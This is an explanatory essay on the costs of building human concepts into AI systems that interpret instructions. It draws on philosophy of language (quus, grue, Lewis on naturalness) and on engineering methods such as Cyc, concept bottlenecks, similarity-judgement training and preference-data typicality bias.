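# The costs of building human concepts into AI systems that interpret instructions

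## Why an interpreter of instructions needs prior concepts

People give many AI systems instructions in ordinary language, such as "sort these invoices," "remove the abusive comments," or "bring the green box." An *interpreter* is a system, or part of one, that works out what an instruction means before the system acts on it. In a chatbot, the same trained network interprets the request and answers it. Some robots have a separate module that turns words into a goal.

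Interpreting instructions is harder than it looks, because a word could stand for many concepts or rules that fit everything people have done with it so far. These are its *candidate meanings*. To act at all, an interpreter must favour some of them before the evidence is conclusive, and this initial preference is its *conceptual prior*. One proposal is to build in a prior that favours the concepts people find natural, such as green, shoe or neighbour. The reasoning behind this proposal comes from the philosophy of language, and most of it is decades older than the AI systems it now applies to.

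### Quus and grue

In 1982 the philosopher Saul Kripke, drawing on Wittgenstein, put forward a puzzle about addition. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, restate it for language models. Suppose that someone has never added a number as large as 57 and now meets the sum 68 + 57. The answer 125 seems obvious. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant a different function, "quus":

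x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum the person has ever done fits both addition and quus, and if "plus" means quus, the right answer is 5. The sceptic is asking which function the word stood for, not whether the arithmetic is right, and past sums cannot settle that. Any larger number could replace 57 in the definition of quus, so addition has infinitely many rivals.

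One reply is that the person has a disposition to answer 125, as a trained network has a disposition to give certain outputs. Barman and colleagues answer that the same problem then arises for the disposition, since something must show that it is a disposition to add, not to "quadd", in cases nobody has tried. Kripke's own answer was that a community keeps its speakers to a rule by correcting them. Such correction helps a model less than it helps a person, because a model under test faces a benchmark, which is a fixed list of cases and judgements about them.

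The same researchers report that models trained on addition are nearly perfect at the number lengths they saw in training, but their accuracy collapses on longer numbers. Many of the six published remedies they examined extended this range, but none removed the collapse. This does not show that any model learned a quus-like rule, because a system might have the right rule and fail to carry it out on long numbers. Barman and colleagues expect such a failure to be gradual, so they take the sharp drop as evidence that the models never learned the right rule.

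Nelson Goodman had found a similar puzzle in the 1950s. In Sider's version (*Crash Course on Naturalness*, 2024), a thing is "grue" if it is green and first observed before the year 3000, or if it is blue and not observed before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. So the same evidence fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", even though the second implies that any emerald not observed before 3000 is blue.

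The date in the definition of grue need not be remote. It could be the morning on which a sorting robot starts work with the instruction "put the green tiles in the left bin". All the uses of "green" in the robot's records come from before that morning, so they are consistent with "green" meaning grue. If the robot interprets the word that way, it will put newly arrived blue tiles in the left bin.

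Goodman's puzzle is about what to believe, and Kripke's is about what a word means. According to Weatherson's *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, David Lewis described them as one puzzle. For an interpreter they are the same puzzle, because it has to infer what a word means from a sample of its uses.

### Lewis's answer: fit and naturalness

Lewis was replying to Hilary Putnam, who had argued that reference is far looser than anyone supposes. If the only test of a candidate meaning is its *fit*, or how well it agrees with the way people use the word, absurd interpretations pass. Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, explains how to construct one. Suppose we shuffle all the objects in the world. Each name now refers to the object that the shuffle sends its usual bearer to, and "white" applies to the objects that the shuffle sends white things to. The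 two changes cancel out, so every sentence is true in exactly the same circumstances as before, although hardly any word refers to what we thought.

Lewis, in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), proposed that the missing constraint lies in the things referred to. A property's *naturalness* is the degree to which it marks a real similarity rather than an arbitrary mixture. More natural properties have more *eligibility*, meaning that they are stronger candidates before anyone considers fit. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) ranked the class of silver things highest, followed by metal things, green things, grue things and then countless miscellaneous classes. On his account, the correct interpretation has the best balance of fit and eligibility. Grue is therefore a poor candidate but still a possible one, and Lewis pointed out that the word "grue" does refer to grue.

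To measure naturalness, Lewis started from the fundamental properties of physics, such as mass and charge, which he treated as perfectly natural. Any other property is more natural if it has a shorter definition in terms of these. The definitions of cats, pencils and puddles would be long, and those of the miscellaneous classes far longer. Williams suggests a toy version of the measure, which counts the logical connectives ("and", "or", "not") in each word's shortest definition and adds up the counts for all the words in the language.

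Adding up the lengths is important because an interpreter has to rank whole assignments of meanings to the several words in an instruction. Williams shows that only ordering single properties by naturalness may not be enough. Let A, B and C be three ways of interpreting "rock", "tree" and "human" together. From most to least natural, the order is A, B, C for "rock"; B, C, A for "tree"; and C, A, B for "human". Then A beats B on two of the three words, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so no assignment ranks above both of the others. Total lengths are numbers, so ranking assignments by them cannot produce a cycle like this.

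Putnam objected that any such constraint, once stated, is just more theory, as open to misinterpretation as the rest. Lewis answered that the referents must actually be eligible, whatever we say about eligibility, and that our accepting a sentence stating the constraint is not enough. Similarly, designers can't secure sensible interpretation just by adding the instruction "read all instructions in the natural way", because the interpreter must already have a conceptual prior to interpret that instruction.

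Philosophers disagree about whether Lewis believed the theory. Stalnaker, in *Lewis on Intentionality*, treats the reply to Putnam as Lewis's most detailed account of how thought and language get their content. Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, argues that this is a misreading. On Schwarz's account, Lewis thought that conventions about whole sentences fix what people mean, and he used naturalness only to help settle the content of beliefs and desires and the meaning of sentences too long for anyone to use. Lewis warned at the start of the 1984 paper that he would discuss the issue on Putnam's terms, and Sider also says that Lewis used the theory only as a simple illustration. The evidence seems to favour Schwarz, but the theory can be judged whether or not Lewis believed it.

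Weatherson's middle position is more relevant to design. It holds that naturalness matters to meaning only because it matters to what is reasonable to believe, and we interpret people as broadly reasonable. Weatherson also distinguishes properties that mark deep divisions in nature from properties that people can reasonably generalise about, which Lewis did not. Colours mark no deep division, yet people generalise about them easily and rightly. Nobody could safely generalise about electrons without already knowing that being an electron marks a deep division. If meaning depends on what people can reasonably generalise about, fundamental physics may be the wrong place to look for a measure of naturalness.

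### Measuring length in a human vocabulary

Robert Williams describes an alternative that keeps Lewis's calculation but changes the language in which properties are defined. For a chosen language L, the calculation adds up the lengths of the properties' shortest definitions in L over a whole interpretation, and trades the total off against fit. This gives the theory in Lewis's papers if L is the language of fundamental physics. Williams calls the result "parochial" eligibility when L is a human language such as English. The basic concepts in L are its *base vocabulary*. With a human base vocabulary, the calculation measures *human-relative naturalness*, which is how simple or salient a property is for people, regardless of its place in the structure of the world.

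Williams offers plain English as an extreme case that helps bring out several difficulties. Some concern speakers unlike ourselves, such as French speakers whose colour words might not quite match the English ones, or the imaginary "Ectoplasmians", who live in a world that English has no words to describe. As philosophy, the theory is also circular, because English contains the words "refers" and "true", which the theory was meant to explain. And it looks arbitrary, because it just lists the eligible properties (being a shoe, being string, and so on through the dictionary).

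The charges of circularity and arbitrariness matter much less to an engineer than to a philosopher who wants to say what reference is. The engineer only wants a system that recovers what people mean, and can use a list if it works. But a more technical objection still applies. The English word "that" can pick out almost anything, including a shuffled version of green, so a base vocabulary that contains it can express absurd candidates as briefly as sensible ones. Raw English is therefore unsuitable, and *Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference* (Williams, 2010) proposes a filtered and refined version.

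### A scoring rule

Neither Lewis nor Williams writes the trade-off as a single formula. The compact form below is a reconstruction, made here to show where the choice of vocabulary enters:

score(m) = fit(m) − λ × length_L(m)

Here m is a candidate meaning, length_L(m) is the length of its shortest definition in base vocabulary L, and λ is a positive number that sets how much length counts. The interpreter chooses the candidate with the highest score.

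The rule has an equivalent in Bayesian statistics, where one starts with a probability for each hypothesis and multiplies it by how probable that hypothesis makes the evidence:

P(m | use) ∝ P(use | m) × e^(−λ × length_L(m))

The last factor is the conceptual prior, which is smaller for longer definitions. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so if fit is the logarithm of P(use | m), the two rules always choose the same candidate. Philosophers have proposed related ways of bringing naturalness into the prior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* describes a suggestion by Cian Dorr and John Hawthorne that a reasonable prior might be a weighted average of all sufficiently natural probability functions (complete assignments of starting probabilities), with more natural functions weighted more heavily. The weights apply to whole functions rather than to single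 hypotheses.

In the robot's case, the base vocabulary might contain "green", "blue" and "early", where "early" means that someone first observed the thing before the robot's first morning. Green is then a basic term with no connectives, while grue is "(green and early) or (blue and not early)", which has four. Both fit the record perfectly, so green scores 4λ better under the rule. If λ is 1, the odds in its favour are e⁴, or about 55 to 1.

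Goodman also defined "bleen", the reverse of grue. A thing is bleen if it is blue and early, or green and not early. If the basic terms are instead "grue", "bleen" and "early", grue has length zero and green becomes "(grue and early) or (bleen and not early)", which has four connectives.

| Basic terms | Length of green | Length of grue | Odds when λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| green, blue, early | 0 | 4 | 55 to 1 for green |
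| grue, bleen, early | 4 | 0 | 55 to 1 for grue |

The evidence, the formula and the weight are the same in both rows. Simplicity by itself does not favour green, because the length of a hypothesis depends on which terms are treated as basic. Sider recounts that Lewis knew this problem from work on scientific laws, where anyone can make a theory as short as they like by inventing one predicate that applies to all and only the things in worlds where the theory is true. Lewis responded by requiring basic terms to stand for perfectly natural properties.

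More evidence can overturn such a bad prior. Suppose speakers apply a word in line with its meaning 95 per cent of the time, and a supervisor calls a newly arrived green tile "green". The supervisor is 19 times as likely to say this if the word means green as if it means grue. For a robot with the second vocabulary, one such remark cuts the odds for grue from 55 to 1 to about 3 to 1, and a second makes green more likely by about 7 to 1. By then the robot has probably put some blue tiles in the wrong bin. Another grue-like candidate, with a later date in its definition, will also always fit the longer record perfectly.

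### The case for human concepts

The base vocabulary should be a human one partly because physics does not offer a usable alternative. Williams admits to having no idea what a definition of "shoes and string and sealing wax" in microphysical terms would be. *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction*, by Ned Hall, Brian Rabern and Wolfgang Schwarz in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports a worse possibility that Sider raised in 1995: green and grue may both have only infinitely long definitions in fundamental terms, in which case a rule that penalises longer definitions could not rank them. The entry calls it an "entirely open question" whether the definition-length proposal succeeds, and engineers have to choose a vocabulary before that is settled. Adding the vocabularies of biology and geology would help with cats and rocks. But instructions are also full of artefacts, evaluative terms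 and everyday verbs, and Williams notes that it is still unclear how to define the first two, or many of the verbs, from such a base.

An interpreter of instructions is trying to find out what a particular person meant, so its Bayesian prior should reflect how often people intend each possible meaning. People learn, teach and invent words with human senses and interests. Someone who says "green" has almost certainly never thought of "grue", which applies to things that are green if first observed before some date and blue otherwise. On this view, a prior based on human concepts is a prediction about speakers that can be tested against experience, and it requires no theory of the world's ultimate structure.

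Chalmers gives independent support in *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*. "Gold" refers to the element and not to a mixture of gold and fool's gold, and "plus" refers to addition and not to its deviant rival. Chalmers observes that speakers who know the facts and think them over make the same judgement in both cases. Naturalness seems to affect what a word refers to because it affects speakers' judgements. If it could override those judgements, "Europe" might refer to a rectangle, which is simpler than the continent's actual outline, and everyone would be wrong about where Europe ends. An interpreter that overrode people's judgements about their own words in this way would be useless to those giving it instructions.

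Another argument appeals to convention. Williams, following Hartry Field, compares choosing between some rival accounts of reference to choosing which side of the road to drive on. Two theorists may assign shuffled referents to every word and still agree on when each sentence is true, in which case it matters little which scheme they adopt. Grue is different, because an interpreter that uses it moves different tiles. But the comparison with driving still supports using human concepts. Even if English classifies things in a partly arbitrary way, its speakers have already settled on that way, and a newcomer who wants to cooperate with them has reason to do the same.

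These arguments show that an interpreter needs some conceptual prior, and that one close to its users' concepts is a sensible default. They leave open whether designers should build it in deliberately, as an *explicit prior*, or let the system learn it from training data. Concepts that help a system understand what people mean may also describe the world inaccurately. Building in human concepts therefore has four possible costs: the system may inherit people's biases and mistaken categories, its designers must choose whose concepts to use, it may be slow to correct users whose categories are wrong, and it may perform worse on tasks for which human concepts are too crude.

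## How human concepts are built in, and how firmly

Designers who want an explicit prior can write human concepts down in logic, force every decision through a fixed list, train a network on people's judgements, or describe the concepts in a document for the model to learn from. Some of these methods take far more work than others. They also differ in how firmly the concepts hold when evidence points against them.

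### Hard and soft priors

A *soft prior* disfavours some concepts, but evidence can outweigh it. A *hard prior* excludes them altogether. Suppose an interpreter starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that a word stands for a familiar human category and not for one particular rival. It then meets an observation that is twice as probable if the rival is correct. By Bayes' rule the odds halve, to 500 to 1. After n independent observations of this kind:

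odds for the human category = 1,000 / 2ⁿ

Ten such observations bring the odds to 1,000 to 1,024, or roughly even. After ten more, the odds favour the rival by about 1,000 to 1.

A strong soft prior therefore delays a switch to the rival without preventing it. Starting at a million to 1 instead of 1,000 to 1 only doubles the number of observations needed to reach even odds, from about 10 to about 20. Weak evidence lengthens the delay more. If each observation favours the rival by only 1.1 to 1, an interpreter that starts at 1,000 to 1 needs about 73 observations.

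If the rival has probability zero, no evidence can raise it, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero. Designers usually exclude the rival by leaving it out of the vocabulary, rather than by setting its probability to zero, so the system cannot represent it. A sorting robot that cannot represent "grue" will never infer a grue-like rule and put blue tiles in the green bin, but it will also misunderstand someone who asks for the grue tiles.

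A prior that evidence can easily change during training may be hard to change once the system is in use. Many networks' weights stop changing when training ends, and after that only the current input or conversation can shift an interpretation.

### Cyc: concepts written by hand

The most ambitious attempt to write human concepts down was Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984. Its core is an ontology, a formal catalogue of kinds of things and the relations between them. Lenat wanted it partly to interpret language. If police arrest demonstrators because "they feared violence", "they" means the police, but if the reason is that "they advocated violence", "they" means the demonstrators. The grammar is identical, so a listener has to know something about police and demonstrators to tell which group is meant. Lenat (1995) argued in *CYC* that a machine could not pick up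 such knowledge by reading, because it would already need the knowledge to read. People would have to write the first million statements, and machine learning could then take over from the mid-1990s.

By 1995 Cyc's staff had entered about a million statements, using about 100,000 basic concepts. One was that half a lump of peanut butter is also a lump of peanut butter, whereas half a table is not a table. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how the staff took random passages of text and looked for places where the writer relied on the reader's common sense. If someone leads a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet", the head must be the horse's, because barns don't have heads. A staff member would generalise this knowledge as far as it stayed true in normal cases ("animals have heads"), translate it into logic and check it against what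 Cyc already contained. Cyc's reasoning programs then drew conclusions from the statements and could list every step, with the source of each premise.

The statements are fairly flexible. Each is true by default and within a stated context, so Cyc can treat people's hearts as normally out of sight but make an exception for heart surgery. The team originally attached a numerical certainty to each statement. They stopped because nobody knew the real probabilities, and dozens of people were inventing figures that had to be consistent with one another. Cyc instead compares arguments for and against a conclusion. Most statements therefore have no probability that many small pieces of evidence could gradually change.

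Cyc's base vocabulary is harder to change. The system can combine terms, for example to refer to the liquid form of nitrogen without a separate entry for liquid nitrogen. But if no combination of existing terms expresses a concept, a person has to add it.

By 2023, Cyc had taken about 2,000 person-years of work and held tens of millions of hand-written statements. Lenat and Marcus report that enlarging the team generally lowered its total output. Cyc's general theorem prover was so slow that it timed out on more than a million queries in a row, so the team switched it off and relied on over 1,100 specialised reasoners. Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, puts the project's cost at $200 million and judges it a failure because the breakthrough that Lenat repeatedly predicted never came. Lenat and Marcus thought Cyc could still be useful alongside language models, which lack its traceable reasoning.

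Cyc's history is strong evidence against using hand-written concepts as the main way to understand everyday instructions, especially since language models now resolve pronouns like those in Lenat's examples without anyone writing the rules. Hand-written concepts may still be useful in a narrow field with a stable vocabulary.

### Concept bottlenecks

A *concept bottleneck* asks much less of its designers. They choose a list of concepts and label training examples with them, and a network learns the rest. The network has two parts:

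concepts = g(input)
decision = f(concepts)

For the tile-sorting robot, the list might be "green", "blue", "square" and "cracked". The first part, g, estimates from the camera image whether each concept applies. The second part, f, uses only those four estimates to choose a bin. A supervisor can read the estimates, and if the robot has wrongly marked a tile as cracked, the supervisor can correct that estimate and f will choose again.

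Training decides how much weight f gives to each concept, so the designers do not have to specify how much a crack matters. But f receives only the four estimates, not the image, so it must put any two tiles with the same estimates into the same bin. This makes the list of concepts a hard prior. If the supervisor starts calling tiles "bad" when they are too thin, the robot cannot learn this rule from any number of examples unless thickness correlates with something on the list. Otherwise, someone has to add "thin" to the list, label examples of it and retrain the network. This restriction can also reduce accuracy.

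### Training on human similarity judgements

People reveal their concepts when they judge which things are alike, and a network can learn from these judgements without being given a list of concepts. A vision model represents each image as a point in a high-dimensional space, where images the model treats as similar are close together. *Representational alignment* is how closely these similarities match people's judgements.

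Cognitive scientists often use the odd-one-out task to measure how similar things seem to people. A person sees three pictures and picks the one that doesn't belong, which shows that the other two seem most alike. Given a fox, a cat and a starfish, most people pick the starfish. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) reports that most vision models pick the cat, because they depend more on background colour and texture.

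A dataset called THINGS contains millions of these human choices, but they cover fewer than 2,000 objects. Lampinen and Greff explain that large models trained directly on so few images overfit to them and forget many of their earlier skills. In a *Nature* paper, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, avoided this with three steps:

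1. **Teacher.** The team froze a trained vision model and fitted one small transformation on top of it, x′ = Wx + b, where x is the model's representation of an image. They chose W and b so that the new similarities would predict people's choices, including how uncertain people were. A penalty kept W close to a plain rescaling, so that the teacher would keep most of its earlier knowledge.
2. **Distillation.** They sorted the teacher's representations of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, into clusters. Then they drew sets of three images, two from one cluster and one from another, and used the teacher to estimate how a person would judge each set. This produced millions of simulated judgements on a million images.
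3. **Student.** They trained other vision models to reproduce the teacher's estimates.

The estimates are probabilities. If the teacher gives the three possible pairs similarities of 2, 1 and 0, to take invented numbers, the standard conversion gives them probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 per cent of being the most alike. The preprint by Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) sets out the student's training objective, which in simplified form is to minimise:

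divergence(teacher, student) + μ × ‖θ − θ₀‖²

The first term measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. In the second, θ stands for the student's current weights and θ₀ for its weights before this training, so μ controls how strongly training penalises moving away from what the student already knew. The human judgements move the student towards human groupings, but no concept ever has probability zero.

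The team tested the student models on new odd-one-out judgements from 473 people. Before training, one image classifier matched the majority answer 36 per cent of the time on sets drawn from broadly different categories, where guessing would give 33 per cent. The best model reached 57 per cent. After training, every model scored between 66 and 69 per cent. An individual person matches the majority of the others about 62 per cent of the time on these sets. The models' internal maps also changed. One classifier had placed lizards near plants and fruits with similar textures or backgrounds, and after training it placed them near other animals.

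The students also became better at ordinary vision tasks. When they learned each category from a single labelled image, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons across ten datasets, including a 2.7-fold rise for one model on pictures of pets. Accuracy also improved on all four benchmarks of distribution shift, where the test images come from different subpopulations than the training images. On photographs chosen because models tend to misclassify them, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points, about as much as with methods designed for that problem.

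This is the best evidence so far that human concepts can make a system more capable as well as easier to understand. But the correct answers in these tests are human categories, such as kinds of pet and flower, so a model that already groups things as people do should have an advantage. The tests also involved recognising images, whereas a system that interprets instructions must also work out what a speaker wants.

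### Priors distilled from a Bayesian model

Another method assigns an explicit probability to every concept and transfers the resulting preferences into a network. McCoy and Griffiths (2023) applied it to grammar in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*. They first wrote a Bayesian model that builds artificial languages from a few basic operations, such as joining symbols, choosing between them and repeating them. For example, the language AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on needs little more than the instruction to repeat AB. Languages with shorter definitions get higher probability, so this is the kind of prior Lewis had in mind, except that the researchers chose the base vocabulary.

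They then sampled many languages from the model and used them for meta-learning, which trains a network to be good at learning. In each round, a copy of the network learns one language from some sample strings and is tested on others. The training procedure uses the copy's errors to adjust the original network's starting weights so that the next copy learns faster. After enough rounds, the starting weights encode the Bayesian model's bias toward simple languages.

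McCoy and Griffiths tested the resulting network on 56 artificial languages it had not seen. An ordinary network needed about ten times as many examples as a purely Bayesian learner to do equally well. The network with the distilled prior needed about as many as the Bayesian learner. It took at most two and a half minutes per language, while the Bayesian learner took between one minute and seven days.

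The distilled prior's advantage on real English was smaller. The researchers trained networks on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to children, and measured perplexity, a score that falls as a network gets better at predicting the next word. The prior lowered perplexity from 19.75 to 19.67. For a small network trained on one thirty-second of the text, it lowered perplexity from 57.4 to 51.2. The prior also helped with sentences that nest phrase within phrase ("the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen"), where a preference for repetition ought to help.

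The prior is soft because it exists only in the starting weights, which later training can change. Large networks trained on very little English text gained almost nothing from it. McCoy and Griffiths suspect these networks had too little English to readjust a prior suited to artificial languages of at most ten symbols. They also found the method worked less well on Transformers, the networks behind most current language models. The operations came mainly from a standard computing notation that resembles natural language in some ways, so the prior is only loosely a human one. *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (2024) applies the same three steps to a prior over concepts, which is closer to what an interpreter needs.

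### Definitions in a written specification

Companies that develop language models also publish documents, with names such as "model specification" or "constitution", that describe how a model should behave and define some important words. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models distinguishes "operators" from "users" by their role in a conversation, whatever kind of entity they are. It mostly uses words such as "good" and "ethical" in their ordinary sense, without a special definition.

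A developer can train a model on such a document, grade the model's answers against it, or include it in the text that the model receives before each conversation. In every case the model has to interpret the document's definitions using the concepts it already has, so Putnam's "just more theory" objection applies to those definitions too.

Written definitions are soft priors even when the wording is absolute. Training on a rule that contains the word "never" makes some interpretations much less likely but not impossible, and an unusual request may still lead the model to one of them. To make the rule a hard constraint, developers would need something outside the network, such as a separate program that blocks certain actions. The definitions are easy to edit, but if they took effect through training, the model will not follow the new version until developers train it again.

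### Working out what people want when their concepts differ

Similar concepts can also help a system to infer people's goals from what they do. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Ho and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who wants coffee and would much rather buy it from a bakery than from a fast-food restaurant. She can reach the bakery only by going through a building, but she doesn't realise that the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes that she knows it is unlocked will conclude that she prefers the restaurant.

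The standard way to infer goals from behaviour, inverse reinforcement learning, makes this assumption. It looks for the rewards R that best explain a person's path, on the premise that the person plans with an accurate picture T of how the world works. Rane and colleagues infer two things together: the rewards, and the simplified picture T̃ that the person may really be using. They also give a limit on how much worse an observer can do on the real task by ignoring T̃:

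performance gap ≤ γ × R_max / (1 − γ)² × D

D is the largest difference between the predictions of T and T̃ for any single action, R_max is the largest possible reward, and γ, which is below 1, sets how much future rewards count. The factor γ / (1 − γ)² is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99. A small misunderstanding can therefore produce a large gap in tasks with long horizons, although the formula gives only the worst case, not the usual size of the gap.

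To see whether the problem arises in practice, the researchers built small mazes with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Blocks stood in the way, and some had notches that a person could walk through. In the hardest scenario, the simulated person preferred the pink goal but didn't understand notches, and so reached pink in only one maze out of three. The standard method confidently inferred that the person preferred yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred pink.

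Of 100 people who watched the same paths, 70 per cent also gave the correct answer in this scenario, and at least 98 per cent did in the other three. Their judgements correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's and at 0.76 with the standard method's. These correlations are based on only four scenarios, so the difference between them is less convincing than the correct answers in the hard case.

The standard method failed because it had a hard prior that everyone sees the maze as it is. It gave no probability to a person overlooking notches, so more paths of the same kind would only have strengthened its mistaken conclusion. The experiment therefore supports including people's concepts among the possibilities a system considers, even when those concepts are cruder than the system's own, but it doesn't support restricting the system to them. The researchers had also specified in advance which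 misunderstanding the joint method should look for, and they accept that a hand-coded model like theirs would be clearly insufficient in real settings, where people might overlook any of countless features.

### What an explicit prior adds to the cost

Some costs come with any prior that resembles people's, however the system acquired it. A network that learned its concepts from text can share people's biases and crude categories just as easily as one whose designers wrote the concepts in. Other costs arise only when someone has to state or collect the concepts and then maintain them.

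| Method | What people supply | Hard or soft | How people revise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written ontology (Cyc) | Concepts and statements in logic | Hard vocabulary, flexible statements | Write and check new entries |
| Concept bottleneck | A list of concepts and labelled examples | Hard | Extend the list, label examples, retrain |
| Similarity judgements | Odd-one-out choices | Soft | Collect new choices, retrain teacher and students |
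| Distilled Bayesian prior | Basic operations and their probabilities | Soft | Change the operations, repeat the meta-learning |
| Written specification | Definitions and rules in prose | Soft | Edit the text, usually train again |

The amount of labour varies enormously. Cyc's staff checked every statement by hand, while Muttenthaler and colleagues used an existing set of human choices and had a machine produce the rest. Some hand-written rules also save a lot of work. Cyc would have needed about a hundred million statements to distinguish every pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing, such as mice and moose. Its staff instead wrote one rule, which assumes that two biological groups don't overlap unless one is part of the other.

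Omissions are harder to deal with than labour, because nobody knows what has been left out. Lenat noted that the statements Cyc needed were too obvious to appear even in children's books, and people listing concepts can easily miss some for the same reason. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) says that a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian because the system had no concept of crossing a street without using a crosswalk.

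In return, some explicit priors are easy to inspect. An engineer can read a concept bottleneck model's list of concepts, or trace an error in Cyc's reasoning to the faulty statement and change it. Similarity training and distillation also put human preferences into a network deliberately, but they leave those preferences spread across its weights, where nobody can look up how the network represents a concept such as "lizard".

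Revision matters most when the prior is hard. As long as a system keeps learning, evidence can gradually correct a mistake in a soft prior. If a hard prior leaves out a concept, the concept stays missing until a person notices, because the system cannot represent it and so cannot detect the gap.

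## Biases and mistaken categories that come with human concepts

Human concepts can bring errors into an AI system in two ways. People's judgements contain systematic errors, and a system that learns to reproduce those judgements learns the errors too. A category can also be mistaken, because it groups things that have less in common than people suppose or refers to something that doesn't exist. A system that reasons with such a category can reach false conclusions even if every step of its reasoning is valid.

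Better judges can correct errors of judgement but not mistaken categories. If raters misjudge which of two medical answers is more accurate, a company can hire doctors. But if the doctors use the same mistaken category as everyone else, their careful ratings will only train the system to apply it more consistently.

### Errors of judgement that training copies

Companies turn a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into an assistant through further training called post-training. This usually includes training on preference data, which people create by comparing two answers and picking the one they think is better. The training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. Like odd-one-out training, it treats people's choices as the right answers.

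Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that these choices contain a *typicality bias*, meaning that people favour familiar text even when it is no better. They tested this on 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and overall helpfulness separately. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings. The team measured how typical each answer was by the average probability that a base model gave to its tokens (words or pieces of words). Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. An answer's predicted chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when it went from clearly less typical than the other answer to clearly more typical, a change of two standard deviations.

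The researchers describe the raters' preferences with a simple model:

reward = true quality + α × log P_base(answer)

Here α is the weight that raters give to typicality. The estimates were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. A system that predicts the raters' choices perfectly will reproduce this term along with the rest, so a more accurate model of the raters doesn't help. The usual training method maximises the reward, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the base model. *Verbalized Sampling* derives the result:

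P_trained(answer) ∝ P_base(answer)^γ × e^(true quality / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose two answers are equally good and the base model favours the more familiar one by 2 to 1. With invented values of 0.5 for α and 0.1 for β, γ is 6 and the odds become 2⁶, or 64 to 1. The measured values of α can't be used directly in this formula, because the team estimated them from per-token averages and the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

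A similar effect on interpretation would make a soft prior much harder to outweigh. If the odds favor the familiar reading of an instruction by 2 to 1, one observation that is twice as probable under the rival reading makes the odds even, but at 64 to 1 it takes six such observations. It is still an open question whether training also sharpens the way models read instructions, because Zhang and colleagues studied the text that models write.

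Their evidence for the bias is good but not conclusive. Answers with the same correctness rating can still differ in clarity, and familiar wording is often easier to follow. Some of what the team counts as bias may therefore be a reasonable preference for readable answers.

Follow-up work in 2026 suggests that preference data is only one cause of the narrowing. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* compared 13 models from the Olmo 3 family on 15 tasks and found that the same training method affected diversity differently depending on the data used earlier. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of small models through each stage of training and had them write 1,389 short stories. Measured with an unrelated base model, the trained models' stories were 7 to 9 per cent less surprising per token in one family and 24 to 25 per cent less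 in the other. Nearly all of this change came when the models learned to imitate example answers, before any training on preference data.

Nik Khah and Bahreini also asked the models at each stage to judge which of two stories was better. Training made the models' own writing more predictable, but it barely changed how much they favoured the more predictable story. The estimated increase was always below one percentage point, though with only ten writing prompts, the data can't rule out an increase of about five points for the pairs that differed most.

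Models can also still produce less typical answers after training. Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers with a probability for each, and this raised diversity in creative writing by 1.6 to 2.1 times. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that asking for a full list of answers, without probabilities, works about as well.

### Typical images and sweeping summaries

Typicality can also distort judgements of whether something fits a description. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) tested the automatic scores that developers use to check whether an image matches a request. One request described an animal beside a pond, with a single small branch behind it. The correct image showed a cockroach and one branch. The incorrect image showed a cat, a more typical animal, but did not match the description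 of the branch.

The majority of human judges picked the correct image in 82 to 91 per cent of cases, depending on the subject. Three scoring systems trained on human preferences picked it in only 25 to 62 per cent, where guessing would give 50. A failure to notice branches does not easily explain scores well below 50 per cent, which suggest that the systems favoured the typical animal. An interpreter with this fault would treat "bird" as meaning something like "robin".

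But people mostly got these cases right, so the systems were not simply copying human errors. CLIPScore, which measures how closely an image matches a text and does not rely on human ratings of images, did just as badly, at 25 to 32 per cent. The errors more likely came from associations between words and typical pictures in the training data. The researchers also trained a scoring system on pairs like these, and it chose correctly at least 91 per cent of the time. But its agreement with the human judges' individual choices remained low, so it may have learned the test better than the underlying skill.

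Summaries of science show another systematic error. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. They looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion:

- replacing a claim about the people studied with a claim about a whole category;
- moving a result from the past tense to the present;
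- turning a finding into a recommendation.

One study found that the drug dulaglutide, at two particular doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A model's summary of the study described the drug as an effective and safe treatment for such patients.

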